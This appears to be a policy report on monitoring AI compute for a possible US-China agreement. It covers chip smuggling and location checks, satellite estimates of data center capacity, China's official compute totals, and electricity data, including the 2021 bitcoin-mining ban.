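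At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. That is less than a quarter of the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025. For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China.

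Even 290,000 is about three times the number of H200s that Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would represent, so a limit on legal sales would have been a poor measure of how much American compute China was getting.

Licensing can also make smuggling harder to recognize. As long as Washington banned all H200 sales to China, any H200 there was evidence of a violation. Once Washington approved some sales, investigators needed a serial number and a sales record to tell a legal chip from a smuggled one.

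Officials can disagree about the evidence even within one government. In November 2026 House Democrats asked for records of an investigation into a suspected diversion of chips through Singapore to find out whether officials had mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could help prove its own location, because no signal travels faster than light. A check would work like this:

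1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server confirms the signature and measures how long the round trip took.
4. The monitor calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered: speed × time ÷ 2.

If the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way. Light travels 1,500 kilometers in that time, so the chip must be within that distance of the server. Signals in optical fiber move at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 kilometers. A cautious monitor would use the larger figure unless it knew the whole route was fiber.

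If a company says its chips are in southern Malaysia, a server in Singapore could test the claim by timing their replies. Shenzhen, in mainland China, is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to travel there and back through fiber, and 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply within 10 milliseconds would therefore rule out Shenzhen. A smuggler could leave another computer in Malaysia to reply, but that computer would need the chip's secret key.

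The delay in a chip's reply sets only an upper limit on how far away the chip is. A busy network can slow the reply from a chip that is where it should be, and each extra 10 milliseconds adds about 1,000 kilometers to the limit in fiber. A slow reply is therefore a reason to test again, and treating it as proof of smuggling would raise many false alarms. A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, switched off or in storage.

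Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it would not have shown whether the H200s that had to stay in Hong Kong had crossed into mainland China, because most of Hong Kong lies within 20 miles of Shenzhen. A monitor would have needed inspectors or sales records to check.

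### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to give the US government a way to check where advanced chips are. The bill allows facility inspections, statements by companies or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Location signals would be much stronger evidence than company statements, which a smuggler can falsify, because a signal from Shenzhen cannot reach Singapore in 10 milliseconds.

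On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Chip Security Act is one of three bills in the group, and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not by December 4. Another of the bills would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after Hopper, for at least 18 months.

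The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects to this delay and to a provision for "periodic" inspections. She argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, since a company that expects auditors can move incriminating equipment. The dummy servers in the March indictment make this a practical concern. An auditor who only counted boxes would have counted the dummies too. Switching the machines on or requesting a cryptographically signed response from each chip might have exposed the deception.

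The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about his account, and nothing in writing supports it. In 2025 the company argued publicly that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would help hackers. Some of the bill's supporters also have a commercial interest in it, as Sputnik describes a letter of support from three companies that develop location-tracking technology.

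Nvidia has since moved toward tracking chips on its own. By November 2026 it required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program to be official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30 it announced that all neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software uses server data and signal delays to assess whether chips are at authorized sites. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

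That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million chips in the ownership count. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. The software will help most with companies that want to remain Nvidia's customers. It is unlikely to find chips already smuggled into China, because their owners have good reason not to install it.

Location checks on chips sold to China itself face the objection Beijing raised about the H20. A chip that reports its position to an American company reveals something about where China keeps its compute. Location reporting does not require a kill switch, but Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's word that the chip had none. This is a form of the transparency–security trade-off, because the feature that would let Washington verify that a chip has stayed with its approved buyer could make Beijing refuse the chip.

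### Chips that serve China from abroad

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting them in another country. A location check would not detect this. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop companies from circumventing export controls this way (BIS, 2026).

An exporter now needs a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a regulatory measure. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

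The same rule requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. These licenses will give Washington better records of who bought what. But to enforce the limit on remote use, Washington must also learn who the data centers' customers are and who owns them. A customer could rent through a subsidiary with no obvious Chinese parent, or divide its work among unconnected sites that each stay below 760 H100s.

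### Counting the chips that China makes

Customs records and Nvidia's invoices are of little use for tracking chips that never cross a border. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures Huawei's AI chips. A chip can go from SMIC's factory to a Huawei data center without any foreign company or customs officer seeing it.

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the figure was at most 200,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated about 805,000. Part of the gap may come from what each was counting. Huawei had obtained more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, from TSMC through intermediaries that hid the real customer. It could assemble these into finished chips in 2025 even if the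 Chinese manufacturer SMIC made few new dies. The purchase also shows that a buyer can deceive a supplier even at a stage of production where there are few suppliers.

Estimates of Huawei's production are easy to misread because some count dies and others count chips, and Huawei's 910C chip contains two dies. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei might produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, which would make only 800,000 chips if every chip were a 910C. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 1.5 million chips.

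A foreign government could try to calculate output from the size of SMIC's factories:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Even a perfect count of the wafers SMIC processes for Huawei could leave an outsider's estimate of chip output wrong by a factor of two. A wafer is the silicon disk from which a factory cuts the dies, and output also depends on the yield, the share of dies that work. Huawei's yield reportedly rose from about 20 to 40 percent within a year. If SMIC processed 60,000 wafers a year for Huawei and each held 80 dies, it could supply 480,000 two-die chips at the lower yield and 960,000 at the higher one.

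As long as China depends on foreign suppliers for high-bandwidth memory, the amount entering the country offers a second way to estimate how many chips Huawei could finish. Stockpiles and smuggling make this estimate less certain, and it will become less useful as Chinese companies learn to make the memory themselves. The third bill attached to the defense package would require companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, to get American permission before servicing restricted tools in China. As a side effect, fewer foreign engineers might see the inside of Chinese factories.

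How much these errors matter depends on the deal. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Even if the true figure were half or double that, it would be 2 to 8 percent of Nvidia's expected output of 23 million. An error of that size would be acceptable in an agreement meant to preserve a large American lead, but not in one that capped China's own stock, because Huawei might make twice as many chips as permitted in a year without anyone outside noticing.

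Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. Monitors would therefore know where to look but would still need access. Inspectors inside SMIC could learn its yields and see which foreign machines it still depends on, which would help Washington design tighter export controls. Counting finished chips at the factory gate, much as American and Soviet inspectors monitored missile plants under the INF Treaty, would reveal less. But anyone who also knew how many wafers went in could calculate the yield, which Beijing has good reason to hide.

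## Data centers: counting them from satellite images

A government that cannot count chips at the factory can look for the data centers that house them. A large AI data center uses so much electricity and gives off so much heat that some of its equipment usually has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Researchers without access to secret intelligence have estimated the computing capacity of dozens of sites this way, so a government with its own satellites and spies should do at least as well.

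The main public example of counting data centers from satellite images is Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project, which now covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts.

### From cooling fans to chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search usually begins with a company announcement, a news report or a social media post about a project. For example, the researchers learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. They knew only the county, so they searched satellite images of it for a large area of freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

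A data center can look like a warehouse from above, so the researchers check for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Few other buildings have all three.

The cooling units are the most useful for measurement, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The researchers identify the type of unit, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove:

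computing power in watts = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. A second formula converts watts to chips:

number of chips = computing power in watts ÷ (watts per chip × server and network overhead)

Epoch AI often uses 1.74 for the second overhead. An H100 draws 700 watts, so with that overhead 79 megawatts would power about 65,000 of them. But satellite images don't show which chips are inside. If the company hasn't disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened.

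Based on the product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's estimate, but the errors have been smaller in practice. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of it, and Epoch expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. However, the researchers tuned the model with some of the same reference data, so it may do worse on unfamiliar designs. It once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

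### Google's data center in Omaha

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* follows one site in Nebraska from November 2021, when workers began clearing the land. The site now has three buildings, with an estimated 237 megawatts for computing and a capacity of 199,000 H100-equivalents. If the power estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.4, the true figure is between 169 and 332 megawatts.

One of the buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model calculates that they can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat, and the water flow listed in a permit document implies almost the same amount. This match is good evidence that the model can measure cooling equipment. But Epoch AI, which also used regulatory filings, puts each building's computing equipment at only 79 megawatts. An analyst who assumed that the towers were running at full capacity would have overestimated the building's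 computing power by a factor of more than two.

The number of H100-equivalents is less certain than the power, because it depends on the chips. All three buildings have the same estimated power, but Epoch AI estimates that the first has 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second 48,000 and the third 111,000, because Google had better chips by the time the third one opened. It projects that a fifth building will add about 400,000 in 2028 without using more power than the others. Computing capacity could therefore grow under a treaty limit on megawatts, as the number of warheads did under SALT I's limit on launchers.

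The same problem affects estimates of Chinese sites. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts. If its chips were as efficient as those in Google's third building, it would have about 239,000 on the same power.

Dates are partly guesswork too. In mid-May 2026 the third Omaha building looked almost complete, so Epoch AI assumed that it opened on June 30. That assumption raised the estimate for the whole site from 88,000 to 199,000 H100-equivalents.

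### What images revealed in Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what images add to public information about two sites. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had worked on Epoch AI's project, so the study is not a fully independent check on it.

The first site was a 100-megawatt data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The study compared the company's announcements with images from May 2024 to November 2025. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before supported the claim. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished the foundations. The steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something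 else by "steel structures," but its original schedule was also wrong. It had promised to open by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

Khazna had a reason to exaggerate its progress, whereas a government exceeding a limit would want to understate its own. Satellite images can reveal either kind of misreporting during construction, which typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

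The second site was Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that the AI company xAI built. The study used it to test how well an analyst could identify equipment. The local utility had said that one substation would supply 150 megawatts. A newer one looked about the same size, so the author inferred another 150, which matched the utility's announcement. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much rougher, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts, while the site's published capacity was 300.

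Memphis is also a small example of outsiders enforcing a numerical limit. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the site by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. Local authorities then approved 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The aerial photographs were taken from a hired plane, and a foreign government could not fly one over China without permission. However, the Federation of American Scientists argues that the turbines could also have been counted from satellite images.

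Images did not show the chips at either site. Pictures taken during construction can reveal how many rows of servers a company plans to install, but once the roof is on, ordinary images show little of what happens inside. Cars in a parking lot show only that people are at work. Satellites that detect heat might show whether a building is operating. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat in patches 3.5 meters across, but the study leaves heat imaging to future research.

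According to the study, satellites are better suited to watching known sites than to finding new ones, because even a very large data center can look too ordinary to pick out. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, monthly images of 100 known sites would cost $1.2 million a year, which is cheap for a government.

### How small a site satellites can find

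Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a computer program in 2025 to recognize data centers in images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in his sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten explain the program's failures by comparing the cooling equipment at different sizes with what ordinary American commercial buildings have:

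| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: the data center needs only about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Slightly: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
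| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air conditioners | Not at all: 43 percent of commercial buildings have them |

Cooling towers make a small data center stand out because they usually serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. But towers make economic sense only for data centers above 5 to 10 megawatts. Smaller ones, some of which fit in a 12-meter container, use the same cooling equipment as neighboring buildings.

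This explanation is better evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts than Clymer's test alone. Four misses are too few to measure how often the program fails on small sites. A program that recognized half of all small sites would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The detection rate also doesn't count false alarms, and a program that wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

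Whether it matters that satellites can miss sites of up to 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on what an agreement prohibits. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. At 40 percent of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. Satellites could therefore help enforce a ban that covers only the largest runs, but they would be a poor check on the strictest proposal.

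### Concealment and training across several sites

These results apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. A hidden site would have to be larger before monitors could be confident of finding it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden data centers with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also stress that there is little research on the question.

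A hidden site of 100,000 would have about 9 percent of the capacity of the largest known data center, xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at 1.1 million. It would be too small to overturn a large American lead in compute, but it could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in less than ten months, which is enough to break any of the four proposed bans.

A satellite image may show several data center buildings, but it does not show whether they are being used to train the same model. Developers have traditionally kept the chips for a large training run close together because the chips must constantly exchange results. Newer methods need less communication, so the same run can use chips in smaller, separate facilities. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them.

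As these methods improve, a cap on the size of each site will do less to limit training. Negotiators could instead cap each country's total compute, but then monitors would have to account for small sites as well as large ones.

### Why American sites are easier to find

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch AI's project covered about 15 percent of the world's AI compute in November 2025. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because the researchers concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a great deal of compute.

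Most of the sites covered are in the United States, where public records provide much of the information. Backup generators burn diesel, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit. The application may give the number and size of the generators, the address, the owner and blueprints, and local governments often post these documents online. In Memphis, the utility published a satellite image with the substations marked.

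Only three of the 86 sites in Globaïa's *The Build-out*, an online map that uses Epoch AI's data, are Chinese. Globaïa attributes the low number to the limits of open sources and warns against reading it as a measure of where companies are building. An official Chinese report counts 42 large "intelligent computing clusters," according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The two lists may define a site differently, but the gap is large. Satellite images of Chinese sites can also be harder to interpret, because their substations are often indoors, while American ones are usually outdoors.

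China could check many American sites by reading permits and newspapers, while the United States would depend more on its own satellites and spies. An agreement with the same terms for both countries would therefore give China better information at lower cost. American intelligence agencies may make up some of the difference, but they could not show their best evidence to other countries without revealing how they obtained it.

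### How much compute China has

Chinese officials publish a national total for AI computing capacity in EFLOPS, or 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, in which one EFLOPS equals roughly 1,000 H100s. Global Times reported that the total had reached 1,590 EFLOPS by the end of 2025. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), a report from a government press conference, gives 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September 2026.

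The latest total equals about 2.6 million H100s if officials still used 16-bit arithmetic, but only 1.3 million if they had switched to 8-bit arithmetic, in which chips are about twice as fast. They probably did not switch, because China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, which implies a June 2025 total that matches Tao's figure.

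Outside estimates start from different evidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up chips from every source:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

The 90 percent confidence range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from smuggling and foreign rentals. ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when American prosecutors announced the $2.5 billion server case in March 2026.

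Without the foreign rentals, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million, close to the 1.6 million implied by the official figure for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts its median smuggling estimate of 660,000 at roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. The three figures are fairly close, but they are not fully independent because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

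A day after its first estimate, ChinaTalk published a second one based on demand. It estimated that China would need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents to run chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and surveillance, and to train models. ChinaTalk assumed that only 20 percent of the country's chips were in use, because many are idle, in transit or awaiting installation at any time. Dividing 558,000 by 0.20 gives 2.8 million, the same as the count based on supply.

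The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20 percent utilization figure is largely a guess. At 10 percent, the estimate would be 5.6 million H100-equivalents, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. China's industry ministry reported that the country's computing facilities were 71.4 percent utilized in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). At that rate, the same work would require about 780,000. The ministry may be measuring something else, such as how much capacity customers have reserved. Still, plausible readings of "utilization" change the estimate by a factor of seven.

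Errors this large would make a national ceiling hard to enforce. If an agreement limited China to 3 million H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's supply-based range would run from 40 percent below the limit to 60 percent above it. The agreement would also have to specify whether chips rented abroad counted. Satellites can find data centers in Malaysia but cannot identify their customers.

The official total can also be checked against production figures. The total rose by about 1,000 EFLOPS in the first nine months of 2026, equal to about a million H100s. That is more computing power than Epoch AI expected from Huawei's chips in the whole year. Other Chinese chipmakers, imports and smuggling could account for the difference, or officials may be counting equipment that Epoch AI would leave out.

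Beijing could reduce the uncertainty by declaring its sites. Foreign analysts could check a list of locations and capacities against satellite images, as the Federation of American Scientists did with Khazna's announcements, but they could not check a national total this way. China Daily reported that the industry ministry says it now monitors computing power nationwide, so China probably has much of this information already. But a list could also expose military sites and show Washington where its export controls were failing, risks that satellite monitoring without a list avoids.

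### People, purchases and leaks

Other sources of information can supplement satellite searches for data centers. A large data center needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. It also needs chips, whose sales leave records. Epoch AI has found many of the sites it tracks by following news and social media, and it came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for one of Meta's.

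This is a good reason to doubt that a country could keep a very large data center secret for years, but it applies less to small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that small sites employ fewer people and attract less attention, so they leave fewer traces of every kind. Human sources therefore become less useful at the same sizes that satellites begin to miss.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It estimates that two cooperating governments could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips by combining visible sites with customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. A government without the other side's cooperation would probably miss more.

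## Electricity: grid capacity, site power and bitcoin mining in China

Electricity is China's clearest advantage, and Beijing might want to bargain with it. A deal could cover the capacity of a country's power plants, the power that reaches particular AI sites, or traded goods such as transformers and fuel. Outsiders can observe power plants and traded goods quite well. The power that reaches AI sites matters most for AI but is much harder to observe, which makes it difficult to use power records to find data centers that satellites miss.

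### How much power each country has

Power plants are hard to hide, because satellites can photograph dams, cooling towers and solar farms. Both governments also publish totals. China had 4,160 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, up 10.9 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). The United States had 1,297 gigawatts in April, according to EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026). (The EIA, or Energy Information Administration, is the US government's energy statistics agency.)

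Independent groups check these totals. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit, lists large power plants around the world individually and confirms many of them with satellite images, though rooftop solar panels are too small for such a list. The American Public Power Association's *America's Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (2026) puts US capacity at nearly 1.4 terawatts, up to 8 percent more than the EIA's figure. The two may define capacity differently, since the EIA usually reports what plants can supply in summer, which can differ from the manufacturer's rating. A treaty that capped capacity would have to choose a definition, but an error of 8 percent would be small by the standards of AI monitoring.

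Capacity is only the maximum power that plants can produce, and solar farms produce nothing at night. Chinese plants ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power between January and October, about a third of the time, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). That was 214 hours fewer than a year earlier, because capacity is growing faster than demand.

Comparisons of AI's power demand with a country's grid depend on whether the analyst uses the grid's capacity or its average output. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. It estimates that 30 gigawatts is about 5 percent of the average power the United States generated in 2024 and 2.5 percent of China's.

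Newer figures give similar results. American power plants generated 4,429 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) China used 8,944 terawatt-hours in the first ten months of 2026, according to the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). Dividing each amount by the number of hours in the period gives the average power:

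| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 1,297 gigawatts | 4,160 gigawatts |
| Average power | 506 gigawatts | 1,226 gigawatts |
| 30 gigawatts as a share of capacity | 2.3 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 30 gigawatts as a share of average power | 5.9 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 100 megawatts as a share of average power | 0.020 percent | 0.008 percent |

### Why the grid reveals little about AI

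A site that used 100 megawatts for computing could run about 48,000 H100-equivalents if its chips were as efficient as those at Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia. Nobody could find such a site in national electricity statistics, because the weather alone changes demand by much more than the site uses. Chinese households used about 7.4 terawatt-hours less in October 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because the previous October had been unusually hot. A 100-megawatt site uses about a hundredth of that amount in a month.

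China's official computing total for September 2026 was equal to about 2.6 million H100s. At the Huawei site's efficiency, that much computing would need about 5.5 gigawatts before cooling, less than half a percent of China's average power use. China could therefore double its AI compute without any visible change in its total electricity use.

China also publishes electricity use by industry. Internet data services used 89.2 terawatt-hours in the first ten months of 2026, an average of 12 gigawatts, up 40.8 percent from a year earlier. This is a useful sign of growth, but the category includes computers unrelated to AI and may leave out data centers that banks or telephone companies run for themselves.

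Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* forecasts that Chinese data centers' electricity use will grow by 19 percent a year to 289 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies about 121 terawatt-hours in 2025. The official growth rate implies only about 76 for that year. The difference equals about 5 gigawatts of constant use, nearly as much as all of China's AI chips would need in the calculation above.

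### What happened when China banned bitcoin mining

China's ban on bitcoin mining in June 2021 is a rare test of whether anyone can tell that forbidden computing has stopped. Bitcoin miners earn new bitcoins when their specialized computers guess the answer to a numerical puzzle. Like AI, mining uses large amounts of electricity for computing.

China had 67.5 percent of the world's bitcoin mining in October 2020, according to Cambridge University figures reported by Fortune (2021). Its share was already falling before the mining ban, Cambridge Judge Business School reported, so the ban did not cause the whole decline. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts China's reported share at effectively zero in July and August 2021, 22.3 percent in September, and 21.1 percent in January 2022.

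The Cambridge researchers got these shares from mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and divide the rewards. The pools reported roughly where their members connected to the internet. A miner who connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through another computer, could appear to be in another country. In this data, Germany had 3 percent of the world's mining and Ireland had 2 percent, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either.

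The researchers doubted that the industry had really vanished and returned. Miners could hardly have found or built so many secret sites in a month. More likely, many had kept running and hidden their location until they felt safer. The world total supports this explanation, because it rose by about 16 exahashes per second between August and September (an exahash is 10<sup>18</sup> guesses), while China's reported total rose from zero to 30. Unless miners elsewhere switched off many machines that month, the pools had been crediting Chinese machines to other countries.

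The ban still had a large effect at first. On June 27 the world's total mining power fell to 57 exahashes per second, less than a third of its level before the ban. Analysts can estimate this total from the public record of solved puzzles, so miners could not distort it by hiding their location.

Machines of that period needed roughly 30 to 100 joules per trillion guesses (hashes), so the surviving mining, at 30 exahashes per second, would have taken between 0.9 and 3 gigawatts. That is at least five times the electrical power for computing at Huawei's Inner Mongolia site. The Chinese government wanted to stop this mining and controlled the power grid, but miners evaded the authorities by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over many small sites.

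Bitcoin mining has continued in China, which had 14 percent of the world's total at the end of October 2025, according to figures from the industry tracker Hashrate Index cited in LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Public data does not show where in China the machines are, although TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports that industry sources often point to Xinjiang.

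AI training would be easier to hide than bitcoin mining in some ways. Outsiders could follow Chinese mining only because miners must stay in contact with a pool and bitcoin keeps a public record of total mining. A training run has no such record and can finish without an internet connection. A secret state AI project could also have Beijing's help, while the miners were hiding from Beijing. However, mining machines work independently, so their owners can scatter them more easily than chips that train a model together.

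### The American search for mines

The US government has also had trouble finding bitcoin mines, even though the US has not banned mining. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 mining sites from trade publications, company reports, news articles and mining companies' replies to letters from members of Congress. The agency had both the location and the capacity of only 52 sites. It could estimate maximum power use for 101 sites, which totaled 10,275 megawatts, or 2.3 percent of average US electricity demand.

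The EIA compared this list with an estimate based on Cambridge's data. If the sites ran at 80 percent of their maximum, they would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year, compared with the 25 to 91 terawatt-hours implied by the Cambridge data. The two methods roughly agree, but the range is so wide that most plausible results would fall inside it.

Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* reports that federal law lets the EIA demand information from large energy users, but that private contracts with utilities often hide how much power large mines use. The agency began a mandatory survey of miners in early 2024 but later discontinued it. Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better tracking as an option for the government. The United States would need better records of its own before it could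 give China a reliable list of large computing sites.

### What electricity meters could add

A utility's meters show how much power each customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, while a data center's demand stays high and fairly steady. Koopmanschap and Barten note that many other customers have the same pattern, including bitcoin mines, aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. A utility can easily spot a constant load of 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but can't tell from the load alone whether it is used for AI. At 1 megawatt, a data center's demand also resembles that of a large hospital or a refrigerated warehouse.

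Meter records would be most useful alongside satellite images. A plain warehouse that draws 10 megawatts day and night would be worth visiting, even if it has no unusual cooling equipment. The EIA took a similar approach to five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, where output rose sharply from 2021 and a growing share of the electricity was used on site. But the agency needed press articles and company reports to connect the change to bitcoin mining.

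A power meter at a known AI site would show how hard the equipment was working. ChinaTalk assumes that chips are busy about 80 percent of the time when training models and 40 percent when serving users. On that basis, a 400-megawatt site might average 320 megawatts during training and 160 while serving users. But a reading of 160 megawatts would not rule out training, because half the chips might be training a model while the rest were switched off.

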